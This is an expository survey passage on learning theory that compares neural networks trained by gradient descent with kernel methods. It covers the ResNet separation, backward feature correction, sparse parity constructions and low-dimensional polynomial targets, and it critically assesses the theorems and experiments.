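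Let M be the number of possible sets S. If a kernel method has at most M/1000 examples, its squared error exceeds α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets, for any kernel and any way of choosing the coefficients. For 100 random bits and k = 5, this bound applies to samples of up to about 75,000 examples. The proof is a form of the counting argument, which gives an average squared error close to α² per output, even if the method can also add any linear function to its predictor.

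Suppose k is constant, d₁ is proportional to d and α is about d^(−0.1). The network then needs about d^1.8 examples, which Allen-Zhu and Li call N_res, to reach a risk of α^3.9. Even with N_res^(k/2) examples, or d^(0.9k), no kernel method can get its risk much below α² on most targets. For k = 10, the network needs about d^1.8 examples and a kernel method about d¹⁰. For k = 2, the exponents are 1.8 and 2, so the network's advantage is slight.

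Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a version for running time. It applies to any linear predictor on D fixed features, with unlimited data and any rule for choosing the weights. If D is at most M/1000, the predictor again has squared error above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets. Fitting weights to D features normally takes at least D steps. When d is large compared with 2ᵏ, the network's running time is at most d^c, for a constant c that they do not specify. If k is at least 4c, M is so large that even d^(2c) features, the square of that bound, are not enough.

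Unlike the bound on examples, this theorem covers ℓ₁ regularisation. A kernel with a formula that is quick to compute avoids computing with D features, but the bound on examples applies to it, and reading the examples also takes time.

### The experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on inputs of 30 uniformly random ±1 bits, with 15 outputs. The base signal was the list of products x₁x₂, x₃x₄, …, x₂₉x₃₀. The composite signal in every output was, up to sign, the product of the first four of these, a parity of eight bits. They set α to 0.3. A model that learned the base signal perfectly and nothing of the composite signal would have a squared error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35, and they used this as the threshold for success.

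They compared the three-layer ResNet with two- and three-layer fully connected networks, the corresponding NTKs, and kernels obtained by training only the last layer. They used 500 training examples when training all layers and 1,000 when training only the hidden layers. Widths ranged from 20 to the largest that fit in 16 gigabytes of GPU memory. For each method, they searched over learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and reported the setting with the best test performance. Only the ResNet learned any meaningful part of the composite signal, and the kernel methods performed much worse at every width.

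The kernels' failure is unsurprising, because there are 5,852,925 products of eight distinct bits out of 30, and from 500 examples a kernel that treats all input coordinates alike can capture less than 0.01% of such a product on average. The failure of the fully connected networks is more interesting, because no theorem in the paper implies it. Allen-Zhu and Li left it as an open problem to prove that the ResNet outperforms fully connected networks, and another to prove that fully connected networks outperform kernels.

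A second experiment varied the strength of the base signal by using the label βF(x) + αG(F(x)), with α still at 0.3 and β between 0 and 1. The ResNet learned the composite signal when β was larger than α, but learning it became practically impossible when β was smaller. So, at least on this target, the small α in the theorem matters in practice as well as in the proof.

### How large the advantage is

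The two errors in the comparison, α² and α⁴, are small. With α = 0.3, a linear predictor that learns only the base signal of the parity class explains about 92% of the variance of each output, and with α = 0.1 it explains 99%. Malach and colleagues raise this point about several earlier separations, in which the kernel has a considerable edge and the network has to improve on it. They write that the process of amplifying that edge is "fairly explicit" in the 2019 construction.

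In the parity class, each output contains a bit of S directly, so averaging the product of each output with each input bit soon reveals all of S. A learner could then add the one missing product as a feature and fit its coefficient. This procedure isn't a kernel method, because it uses the labels to choose a feature, but it doesn't need a neural network.

For any constant k, the network's advantage in the number of examples is polynomial. In their survey, Malach and colleagues list a stronger version in which k grows like the logarithm of the input dimension d. The number of possible sets S then grows faster than any polynomial, while the resources the network needs remain polynomial. But α has to shrink exponentially with k, so it falls like a power of 1/d, and the errors being compared become very small.

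The factor 1/α⁸ also makes the number of examples in the network's guarantee large at moderate sizes. For 100 bits, k = 5 and α = 0.3, the formula for the network, k²d/α⁸, gives about 38 million examples before constants and logarithms. The failure of kernels on 99% of the targets is proved only up to about 75,000 examples. The theorems therefore establish no gap at this size, although the experiment found one with only 500 examples on a similar target. The proof probably greatly overstates how many examples the network needs.

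### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, the paper's three NeurIPS 2019 reviewers disagreed about its importance. One recommended acceptance but argued that a single ReLU neuron already gave a separation for many kernels. Yehudai and Shamir had shown that random features cannot learn such a neuron. An existing algorithm based on isotonic regression, which fits an increasing function to data, can learn one on every input distribution. The reviewer also pointed to *Regularization Matters*, an earlier paper that separates neural networks from the NTK.

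The authors replied that isotonic regression does not train a standard neural network by SGD. They claimed that networks can learn better than kernels, and considered it obvious that some other methods, such as Gaussian elimination, can too. The distinction is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from the result about whether networks are necessary. After reading the reply, the reviewer still thought a ReLU neuron was a fine example of a problem that gradient-based methods can solve and kernels cannot.

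Allen-Zhu and Li objected that *Regularization Matters* assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest weights. They tested this assumption on parities of six bits. They first trained a two-layer network on the six relevant bits alone and added zero weights for the other inputs, which gave a solution with small weights and a squared error of 0.12. If SGD could find weights that small from the full input, a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d would be enough. When they trained on the full input with 40 bits and 5,000 examples, the lowest squared error they reached was 0.69, across widths from 200 to 100,000 and many training settings. With 100 bits and 50,000 examples it was 0.98, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

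Another reviewer rated the paper below the acceptance threshold, citing unclear impact and poor exposition. This reviewer asked whether the result needed the skip connection and saw no practical relevance in proving that networks beat kernels, which "everybody takes as granted". The authors answered that their experiments suggested the skip connection helped, and that no one had formally proved what practitioners believed in the distribution-free setting.

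The most technical objection in the NeurIPS reviews concerned the α⁴ limit. For a fixed target, more examples do not reduce the guaranteed error below this limit, so the guaranteed error can tend to zero only if the composite signal vanishes too. The authors accepted that they had no guarantee of vanishing error for a fixed class and called this an important direction for future work. They defended the result by arguing that, for each α, the network reaches an error that no kernel can match with the same number of examples. This is a valid separation at a given accuracy, but it is weaker than learning in the usual sense, where more data can make the error arbitrarily small.

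The same reviewer asked how much of the proof came from the authors' earlier work. The authors acknowledged reusing some lemmas but said that the earlier results were essentially about kernel methods, so the new lower bound implied that those methods could not reach an error of α⁴.

### Whether the separation is distribution-free

Allen-Zhu and Li describe their result as distribution-free. But in October 2026, Barzilai wrote that all previous separations depended on a specific input distribution, and listed their 2019 paper among them. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different notions of success.

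The positive theorem holds for every distribution, provided the inputs are suitably scaled. Inputs made of bits meet this condition automatically because they all have the same length. The lower bound holds only for particular distributions, and Allen-Zhu and Li explain that this is unavoidable, since a kernel method would also learn the target easily if the inputs varied only in a few coordinates. But failure on one distribution is enough to rule out distribution-free learning by kernel methods. For squared error at a fixed accuracy, the 2019 result is therefore a distribution-free separation, and Barzilai's description is too broad because it does not fit the positive theorem.

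Barzilai considers classification mistakes instead of squared error, and dimension complexity likewise depends only on signs. The 2019 class is easy by this measure because α is below 1, so xᵢ plus α times a parity always has the same sign as xᵢ. Using the d input bits as features is therefore enough to get every sign right on every distribution, so the dimension complexity is at most d.

The parity could decide the sign only if the composite signal were stronger than the base signal, and in the experiment with varying β, the ResNet failed in that range. The base signal that helps the network learn the parity also prevents the parity from affecting the classification. The 2019 theorems therefore left open the question that Feldman and colleagues posed seven years later.

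## Backward feature correction: how deeper layers repair earlier ones

The 2019 ResNet theorem left an error that more data could not remove, and for a fixed number of outputs its advantage over kernels was only polynomial. A sequel, *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), removes both limits. It proves that networks of slowly growing depth can learn certain targets to any accuracy in polynomial time, while every kernel method needs more than a polynomial number of examples. But the inputs must be roughly Gaussian, whereas the 2019 guarantee held for every suitably scaled distribution.

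### A target built from repeated squaring

The target is itself a network with L layers, in which every neuron squares its input. Let G₀(x) = x, and let G₁(x) be the list of squares xᵢ², each minus its average. Every later layer takes linear combinations of earlier layers and squares each one:

G_ℓ(x) = (Σⱼ W_ℓⱼ Gⱼ(x))², for ℓ = 2, …, L.

The sum always includes the layer just below. From the third layer on, it also includes at least one layer further down, through a skip connection. The label is a single number,

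y = α₂s₂(x) + α₃s₃(x) + … + α_L s_L(x),

where s_ℓ(x) is the sum of the neurons in layer ℓ. Each squaring doubles the degree, so s₂ is a polynomial of degree 4, s₃ has degree 8 and s_L has degree 2^L.

The first coefficient, α₂, is 1, and each later one is much smaller than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap, so shallow layers determine most of the label and deeper layers make ever finer adjustments.

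The learner is a network of the same form with more neurons per layer and unknown weights. Its task is harder than in the 2019 construction, where the label was a vector that contained the base signal directly. Here the label is one number, and the network has to find features that never appear separately in it.

### The cycle of correction

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the mechanism with a target that has two trainable layers:

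y = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²].

The lower layer can produce polynomials of degree up to 4. Ideally, it would supply x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, so the upper layer would only have to compute a quadratic function of x₁⁴, x₂⁴, x₃ and x₄. Training does not reach this arrangement immediately.

1. At first, only the lower layer has learned anything. It fits the whole label as well as a polynomial of degree 4 can, including whatever part of the upper signal it can imitate. On some input distributions, the best fit is (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)², which differs from x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ by about α.
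2. The upper layer builds on these slightly wrong features. Its inputs are off by about α and its output is multiplied by α, so it reproduces the upper signal to within about α².
3. The lower layer now has much less unexplained signal to imitate. Gradient descent moves its features to something like (x₁² + α²x₃²)² and (x₂² + α²x₄²)², which are off by about α².
4. With better inputs, the upper layer comes within about α³ of its signal, and the cycle repeats.

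With α = 0.1, the error in the lower features falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, and after ten rounds it is about 10⁻¹⁰. The third step is backward feature correction. The 2019 analysis covered only the first two steps, so its error stopped at a fixed power of α. In practice, SGD updates both layers together, so the corrections happen continuously rather than in separate rounds.

A second difficulty is that the lower layer can fit x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ perfectly with the wrong features. The same function equals (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 + (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5, and no quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and these two terms gives the upper signal. The extra neurons solve this problem because, with random initial weights, the lower layer learns many features of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)² with different a and b. Each is a combination of x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴, so three of them are normally enough for the next layer to recover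 x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately.

### Training one layer at a time

Layer-wise training fits the first layer, freezes it, then fits the second on top of it, and so on. In the example, as in the 2019 construction, this would leave an error of about α in the lower features, and in a deeper network that error would carry into every later layer.

The algorithm in the theorem also introduces layers in order, each when the loss falls below a set threshold, but it keeps training the earlier layers. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that true layer-wise training is unlikely to reach good accuracy on their class, but they do not prove that it fails.

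Later theorems show that some deep targets can be learned without backward feature correction. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that layer-wise SGD on residual networks learns a broad class of hierarchical functions. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can efficiently learn functions defined by a random hierarchical grammar. In their analysis, layer-wise training is enough if the intermediate layers receive a clean signal from the labels and the relevant features are weakly identifiable. The example above lacks this clean signal because the lower layer receives its own target mixed with the upper layer's.

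*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) constructs a target, the "deep staircase", whose later features can be recovered only with a backward signal. The paper's forward-only method recovers the first feature, and adding backward correction also recovers the hidden ones. So whether a deep target requires joint training depends on how its layers contribute to the label.

### What the network can learn

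The positive theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians with suitable scales, and that no weight matrix in the target stretches or shrinks vectors too much. The depth L must grow more slowly than log log d, and each ratio α_(ℓ+1)/α_ℓ must be below a small negative power of d. Under these conditions, for every ε between 0 and 1, a variant of SGD reaches an expected squared error of at most ε² with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d/ε, with a degree that does not depend on L.

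The network cannot reduce its error to, for example, 1/d⁴ by ignoring the last layer. That layer's coefficient, α_L, can be at least 1/√d, so leaving the layer out would cause a far larger error.

A further theorem bounds the error that remains in a lower layer's features. Once the first ℓ layers fit the label as well as they can, the error in layer j's features is at most about α_(ℓ+1)/α_j, up to a rotation. Suppose the coefficients of layers 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training layer 2 alone leaves its features off by at most about 0.1, and adding layer 3 reduces this to about 0.01. After layer 4 is added, no untrained signal remains, and the error shrinks along with the loss.

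The proof has to follow SGD's path because other weights could give the same small loss with quite different intermediate features. Allen-Zhu and Li show that gradual training avoids those weights.

### Why kernels need so many examples

The targets that are hard for kernels have one neuron per layer. Each neuron receives a sum of p = 2^(L−1) randomly chosen input coordinates, scaled by 1/√p. The inputs are again Gaussian, so the positive and negative theorems apply to the same distribution.

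Squaring a sum of p coordinates L − 1 times raises it to the power p, and expanding this power gives a term with the product of all p coordinates. Each coordinate is its absolute value times its sign. If the absolute values are fixed, the signs are uniform random bits and the product is a parity of p bits, so the dimension-counting argument for parities applies to every kernel.

If a kernel method has at most C(d, 2^(L−1))/1000 training examples, where C denotes the binomial coefficient, then its squared error is at least of order α_L²/(log d)^(2^(L+2)) on at least 99% of these targets. Allen-Zhu and Li note that α_L can be as large as d^(−0.001). In that case, no kernel method reaches an error of 1/d^0.01 with so few examples, while the network can reach an error such as 1/d¹⁰⁰ in polynomial time. The same bound holds for linear regression on that many fixed features, even with unlimited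 data.

At d = 100, the formula gives a threshold of about 3,900 examples for L = 3, about 186 million for L = 4 and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for L = 5. For any fixed L, the threshold is a polynomial in d whose degree doubles with each added layer. If L increases with d, the threshold therefore grows faster than any polynomial in d.

These figures show only how fast the formula grows. The theorem requires L to be at most (log log d)/100. For L = 3, d would need more than 10⁸⁹ digits, even with logarithms to base 2. The condition keeps the logarithmic factor in the error small compared with any power of d. At d = 100 and L = 3, that factor is (log d)³², or about 10²¹, so the error the theorem guarantees would be practically zero. Real kernels may well fail at this size, but the theorem does not prove it.

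The comparison is still stronger than the 2019 one, because the network's error can fall below any power of 1/d, while the kernel's stays above a fixed power of 1/d. Both lower bounds are for squared error. Allen-Zhu and Li extend their positive theorem to classification, where the label is the sign of the target plus an independent Gaussian input, but they give no corresponding lower bound for kernels.

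### Why two layers are too few

A companion theorem covers two-layer networks whose activations are polynomials of degree up to 2^L, the same total degree as the deep network. For one target with equal weights on all coordinates, such a network needs a number of neurons that grows faster than any polynomial in d as L increases. With fewer neurons, its squared error is at least α_L² divided by a factor that depends only on L.

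The theorem limits what a two-layer polynomial network can represent, so it applies to any training method. The target depends on only two numbers, the sum of the inputs and the sum of their squares. A deep network can compute a high power of such a number by repeated squaring, while a two-layer polynomial network must build it from powers of linear functions. The theorem does not cover two-layer ReLU networks.

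### Experiments on images

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in ordinary ReLU networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained only the first 11 convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network, froze them, and then trained the rest, which gave an accuracy of 69.9%. When they froze only the first three layers and trained everything above, accuracy rose to 78.4%, close to the 79.4% from training all the layers.

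| Layers frozen after the first 11 trained alone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 71.5% |
| 7 | 74.8% |
| 5 | 77.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| None | 79.4% |

Purely layer-wise training did worse still. On moderately wide networks, its test accuracy stopped improving after about three layers.

These results show that features trained without the deeper layers work poorly as inputs to those layers. They do not show that this happens because early layers absorb part of a higher signal, as in the theory. An early layer trained alone might also discard information that later layers need.

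The theory also predicts that the corrections are small. The average correlation between a neuron's weights before and after correction was above 0.92 at every depth tested. However, the runs that trained all the layers included a penalty for moving away from the earlier weights, so this result shows that a small correction is enough for full accuracy, but not that ordinary training would produce a small one. The correlation with the random initial weights was at most 0.13, which is good evidence that training left the NTK regime.

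Another comparison tested whether the theorem's quadratic activations are unrealistic. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network with the activation z + 0.1z² reached 94.68% accuracy in its best run, against 96.27% for the ReLU version and 89.8% for the best kernel method. The quadratic network also normalised its activations, which is standard practice, whereas the theorem cuts off large values instead.

### How much depends on the assumptions

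Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the information gap is typical of image classification. A network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and going from depth 7 to depth 8 adds less than 1%. The gap would produce diminishing returns like these, but the results do not show that the labels come from the kind of hierarchy in the theorem.

Without the gap between successive layers, the method can fail, and they cite their 2019 experiment with a weakened base signal as evidence. The second step of the cycle suggests why. If the upper coefficient is as large as the lower one, errors in the lower features don't shrink, and the next correction starts from features that are no better. The kernel lower bound doesn't require this gap, so there are probably hierarchical targets on which both kinds of learner fail.

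The condition on the inputs is also restrictive. It requires, roughly, that a polynomial with large coefficients cannot be close to zero on most inputs. Uniform ±1 bits violate this because xᵢ² − 1 is always zero and the whole layer G₁ vanishes. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual setting for parities, and it does not help with distribution-free learning.

The formal theorem also restricts width. Even with the most favorable constants it allows, the second layer can have at most d^(1/81) neurons, so two neurons require an input dimension of about 2.4 × 10²⁴. The theorem is about growth rates, and its proof is unlikely to give the true limits of the method.

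Unlike plain SGD, the training procedure adds noise to escape saddle points, initializes some weights from a matrix decomposition, and uses penalties to keep a wide copy of each layer close to a narrow one. The learner also has to know the coefficients α_ℓ and the pattern of connections, or find them by a polynomial-time search. Allen-Zhu and Li regard these features as conveniences for the proof, and the experiments with ordinary training give that view some support.

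### Whether any other algorithm would do

The paper's boldest claim is that no other known simple algorithm learns the class as efficiently. The most obvious alternative is to apply kernel methods in sequence, using the output of each as input to the next. Allen-Zhu and Li concede that two rounds of this achieve their 2019 guarantee. The first kernel learns an approximation to the base signal, and the second uses that approximation as an extra input to learn the composite signal. The kernel lower bounds don't apply to this procedure because the second kernel depends on the labels.

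The paper gives three reasons why sequential kernels should fail on the new class. A constant number of rounds still leaves a polynomial of growing degree in many variables. A growing number of rounds resembles layer-wise training and lacks backward correction. Adding a correction step might not help either, because a small loss does not guarantee good intermediate features unless the learner follows SGD's path. These obstacles are plausible, but none of them proves that sequential kernels fail.

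The claim is also weaker for the targets in the kernel lower bound, which have one neuron per layer, no negative weights and few relevant coordinates. The average of y·xᵢxⱼ is positive if both coordinates belong to the same sum of inputs and zero if either is irrelevant. Averages of y·(xᵢ² − 1)(xⱼ² − 1) similarly reveal the coordinates that enter through G₁. A learner could therefore find all the relevant coordinates from polynomially many examples and fit a general polynomial in those alone. When L grows more slowly than log log d, the number of coefficients in that polynomial grows more slowly than any power of d.

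Every kernel fails on these targets, but a simple method that uses the labels to select coordinates should succeed without a neural network. The stronger case for networks comes from targets with many neurons per layer, where the evidence is that nobody had found another efficient method.

### Three layers and a quadratic feature

Depth can also help without backward correction. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) study targets of the form g(xᵀAx), with an unknown matrix A, an unknown one-variable function g, and inputs uniform on a sphere. They keep the first layer at its random initial weights, take one gradient step on the second layer, and then fit the output weights.

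That single step is enough to find the quadratic feature. After it, the second layer depends on x only through one function. This function is approximately the average of y′K(x, x′) over labelled examples (x′, y′), where K is the first layer's random-features kernel. The averaging shrinks the degree-k part of the target by a factor of about d^k. The target has zero mean and no odd-degree parts, so the quadratic part dominates. If no eigenvalue of A is too large and the average slope of g is not zero, the quadratic part is nearly proportional to xᵀAx. The output layer then only has to fit g, a function of one variable.

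About d⁴ examples are enough for the error to vanish as d grows, even if g is a polynomial of high degree p. Nichani and colleagues compare this with d^(2p) for networks in the kernel regime, a figure they take from Ghorbani and colleagues. For p = 5 and d = 100, that is 10⁸ examples compared with 10²⁰.

The d^(2p) figure applies to rotation-invariant kernels such as the NTK, and the paper does not prove a lower bound that holds for all kernels. But if the learner must handle every rotated copy of the target, the counting argument extends the figure to every fixed kernel. This is because the copies of the highest-degree part spread evenly over d^(2p) dimensions, up to a constant factor that depends on p.

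Nichani and colleagues prove their lower bound for two-layer networks. For the target ReLU(xᵀAx) minus its mean, with a suitable A, a two-layer network needs either superpolynomial width or superpolynomially large weights to match the three-layer network's accuracy. They leave open what more the three-layer network could learn if its first two layers were trained together, which is when backward correction could occur.

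### A depth result that concerns only the NTK

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) keep the input one-dimensional, a point on a circle, and vary only the depth of the target. Their main example is a sawtooth wave, which a network of width 2 can build by applying the same tent-shaped function L times. Each additional layer doubles the number of peaks, so L layers produce 2^(L−1) peaks.

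The NTK favours smooth functions. On the circle, the squared length of the weights needed for a wave of frequency k grows like k², and making the NTK deeper changes this only by a constant factor. Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that NTK regression needs at least on the order of 4^L examples to learn the sawtooth. The best possible estimator for small deep networks needs only L⁴, up to constants and logarithms.

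The 4^L bound is doubtful. The paper's proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function of a given weight length and applies it to the sawtooth, which may not be the hardest such function. Kernel regression has to resolve the sawtooth's frequencies up to about 2^(L−1), which means estimating roughly 2^L Fourier coefficients. At a fixed accuracy and noise level, a number of examples proportional to 2^L should be enough. That is still exponential in L, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but 2^L overtakes L⁴ only beyond L = 16. There may therefore be no gap at L = 12, where the paper reports a roughly 800-fold one.

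The result does not rule out all kernels, because there is only one sawtooth for each L and a kernel could include it as a feature. The argument extends to other kernels that penalise high frequencies in a similar way, such as the Laplace kernel. On smooth waves, the paper found no growing gap, and with 5,000 examples the NTK was more accurate than the network.

The sawtooth is not evidence for trained networks either. The estimate of L⁴ assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting small network, but gradient descent did not find it. For L of about 5 or more, every configuration that Ganguli and Constantinescu tried, including residual networks and several optimisers, did no better than always predicting the mean.

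They therefore used sparse parity to compare the NTK with a network that gradient descent can train. When the label was the parity of four out of 30 bits and there were 10,000 examples, the NTK's test error was 1.01, no better than always predicting zero. A two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units reached a test error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

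## Parities and low-dimensional targets: must a kernel learn a little before a network can learn a lot?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's hierarchical targets, the network starts by learning a simple signal that a kernel method can also learn. A parity on uniform bits contains no such signal. To get networks to learn parities, theorists changed the input distribution so that simple averages reveal which bits the parity depends on, and then asked how weak this signal could be.

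### A parity with a strong hint

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) choose a hidden set A of k of the d input bits, where k is odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the bits outside A are still random, but the bits in A are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The label is always the product of the bits in A. Because k is odd, the product of k equal bits is their common value, so in the second half every bit in A equals the label. Over the whole distribution, the product of a bit and the label averages ½ if the bit is in A and 0 otherwise.

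The learner is a two-layer network whose hidden units start in cancelling pairs, so its initial output is zero. The first gradient for a hidden unit is proportional to the average of y·σ′(⟨w, x⟩ + b)·x. For a good share of the units, the factor σ′ is almost unrelated to the bits in A, so the gradient has large, nearly equal entries for those bits and tiny entries elsewhere. The training step includes a weight penalty that cancels the initial weights, leaving only the gradient. After one step, these units compute roughly σ(τs + b), where s is the sum of the bits in A and τ differs between units.

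The parity depends only on s. For k = 3, s can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the parity is +1, −1, +1 or −1 respectively, a zigzag that a few ReLUs of s can reproduce. The hidden weights hardly move after the first step, so the remaining steps mainly fit the output weights. During those steps the network is close to a kernel method, except that it learned its features from the labels.

Daniely and Malach measure error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. The average of the bits in A has a hinge loss of ½, since its loss is 0 on the half of the distribution where those bits agree and averages 1 on the uniform half. Fixed features can barely improve on this. With N features between −1 and 1 and weight vectors of length at most B, the loss for some choice of A is at least ½ − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2). For k = 50 and d of at least 800, this bound is within 10⁻⁶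 of ½ even with a million features and a weight length of a million.

Unlike the bounds for squared error, this one has implications for classification. If a predictor classified every input correctly with a margin that was not tiny, multiplying its weights by a moderate factor would bring the hinge loss to zero. The bound therefore rules out such predictors unless the features or the weights are exponentially large in k.

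The guarantee for the network is polynomial but far from practical. For a small constant error, d must be at least of order k³⁴, or about 5 × 10²⁸ for k = 7, the smallest k the theorem covers. An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that this requirement is an artifact of the proof. Daniely and Malach trained models to tell whether the sum of the digits in a strip of images was odd or even. All the models did about equally well with one digit, but with three, a ReLU network with 512 hidden units reached almost 80% accuracy, while its NTK version and two random-feature models barely beat chance.

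### A hint that can be as weak as one likes

A linear predictor already solves half of Daniely and Malach's problem. Malach and colleagues asked whether gradient descent always needs such a start, or more precisely, whether training can only increase an advantage that the NTK already has over the zero predictor.

Their main example uses k-sparse parities with a weaker hint. With probability 1 − α the d bits are uniform, and with probability α they are independent with mean ½. The product of a bit and the label then averages α/2^(k−1) if the bit is relevant and α/2^(k+1) if it is not. With d = 128, k = 7 and α = 0.1, these averages are about 0.0016 and 0.0004. Telling them apart takes on the order of a million examples.

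The model has one trainable weight per bit, and all the weights start at zero. While they are small, the output is about 2⟨θ, x⟩, a linear predictor. A fixed module in the network takes over once some weights reach 3/d, and it outputs the exact product of the bits with those weights. Training consists of one gradient step:

1. With step size 2ᵏ/(αd), an exact gradient gives each relevant bit a weight of 4/d and every other bit a weight of 1/d.
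2. An error of up to α/2ᵏ in the gradient changes these weights by at most 1/d, so the relevant weights are at least 3/d and the others at most 2/d.
3. The module selects exactly the relevant bits, and the risk falls to zero.

No kernel comes close. The counting argument limits a kernel's edge on the uniform part of the distribution, and even perfect predictions on the biased part would add only α/2. So for some target, a kernel with p features has an edge of at most α/2 + p/(2M), where M is the number of possible sets, about 94.5 billion in the example. For the NTK of a network with 128 hidden units, the second term is about 10⁻⁷, so the edge is at most about 0.05.

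The edge can also be much smaller. If k grows like log d and α shrinks like a power of 1/d, gradient descent still needs only polynomial accuracy, but for any chosen power of 1/d, no kernel of polynomial size can guarantee a larger edge.

A network with a built-in parity module is odd evidence about neural networks, so Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the same distribution, with d = 128 and k = 7. It learned the parity when α was positive. They have no proof for this network, but the experiment suggests that the effect does not depend on the parity module.

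### When the kernel must have an edge

The edge in this example is small but not zero. Malach and colleagues prove that the NTK must have some edge whenever a network's initial output is zero and gradient descent on the network succeeds even if each gradient contains an error of length up to τ. The true gradient at the start must be longer than τ, since otherwise the error could cancel it and training would never begin. At zero output, the network and its NTK model have the same gradient, so a small step in the NTK model also lowers its loss. If C bounds the length of the gradient features, a step of length a lowers the squared loss by at least aτ − a²C²/2, and the best choice of a gives the NTK an edge of at least τ²/(2C²).

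With m examples, the sampling error in a gradient is about C/√m, so the guaranteed edge is of order 1/m. If a network needs a million examples per step to learn a target, its NTK must have an edge of very roughly one in a million. The theorem applies to each target separately and, with a change of constant, to any smooth loss. However, it assumes that training succeeds even with the most harmful errors of size τ, whereas ordinary sampling errors are random.

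The conclusion can fail if the initial output is not zero. Malach and colleagues show this with "leaky parities", where the target is the parity of any set I of two or more bits. Most examples have uniform inputs and correct labels, but a fraction α of all examples repeat one fixed input, which is +1 at the positions in I and −1 elsewhere, and have labels chosen by coin flip. The inputs therefore reveal I, because the bits in I average α and the others average −α, even though no single bit is correlated with the label.

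The network initially outputs −1 on every input. The difference between its output and the label then averages −1, so the gradient includes the averages of the inputs. The model adds a constant of 5α/3 to each input bit, so the relevant weights grow four times as fast as the rest. After one step the network outputs the right parity, with a risk of at most α that comes from the coin-flip labels.

A fixed kernel cannot use the leak, because its best predictor depends on how well its features match the labels, and the averages of the inputs don't improve that match. The NTK at initialization has an edge of exactly zero. For 100 bits, no kernel with a million features can guarantee an edge of even 10⁻²⁴.

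The kernel again has an edge if it can depend on the input distribution. Malach and colleagues consider training the network with every label replaced by zero. The weights then follow a path that depends only on the inputs, and for squared loss, the NTK at a random point on that path has at least a polynomial edge. In the table below, an edge is polynomial if it is at least some power of the accuracy and the number of steps that gradient descent needs.

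| Network's initial output | Kernel | Edge implied by the success of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | NTK at the initial weights | At least polynomial, though possibly very small |
| Not zero | NTK at the initial weights | None |
| Not zero | NTK at random weights chosen from the input distribution | At least polynomial |
| Not zero | One kernel for all input distributions | None, apart from an exponentially small one |

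The leaky example resembles ordinary training much less than the biased one does. Its inputs reveal the answer, the constant 5α/3 is tuned to the leak, and the network works only because it starts with the same wrong answer on every input. Each target error also needs its own learning problem, because α sets a floor on the risk. Both examples rely on one large step, which Malach and colleagues call "perhaps odd and unnatural", but only the biased one comes with an experiment on a standard network. So a kernel need not learn a little before a network can learn a lot, but the proof relies on an artificial example. When the network's output starts at or very near zero, as in many analyses, the kernel must have a small edge.

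### Targets that depend on a few directions

The hint can come from the target instead of the inputs. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses standard Gaussian inputs, whose distribution is the same in every direction. The target is a polynomial of degree p that depends only on r unknown directions, with r much smaller than d. This setup extends the single-neuron comparison, where r is 1.

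Rotation-invariant kernels need about dᵖ examples for such a target. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends this bound to every linear method on fixed features when the directions are unknown. Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network needs about d²r + drᵖ examples. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 5, that is about 23,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel bound gives 10¹⁰, or about 80 million after dividing by 5!, as the counting argument allows.

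The algorithm subtracts the mean and the linear part from the labels, takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, and then fits the output weights. As in Daniely and Malach's proof, a weight penalty cancels the initial weights. The main part of a hidden unit's new weight vector is proportional to Hw, where w is the unit's old weight vector and H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target does not change in irrelevant directions, so Hw lies in the relevant ones.

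A rough calculation explains the factor d². For a random w of length 1, the signal Hw has length about 1/√d. The noise in an average over n examples has length about √(d/n), so the signal is larger than the noise once n is well above d².

The method works only if H has rank r, so that it can find every relevant direction from the second derivatives. A Hermite polynomial of degree 10 in one direction does not meet this condition, because it is orthogonal to all quadratics, which makes H zero. For some polynomials of this kind, Damian and colleagues prove that a learner relying on noisy correlations between the label and functions of the input needs those correlations to be accurate to within about d^(−p/4). If the noise is ordinary sampling error, this corresponds to d^(p/2) examples, which is again 10¹⁰ for p = 10 and d = 100. They call this conversion heuristic, because their theorem allows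 adversarial errors, while sampling errors are random.

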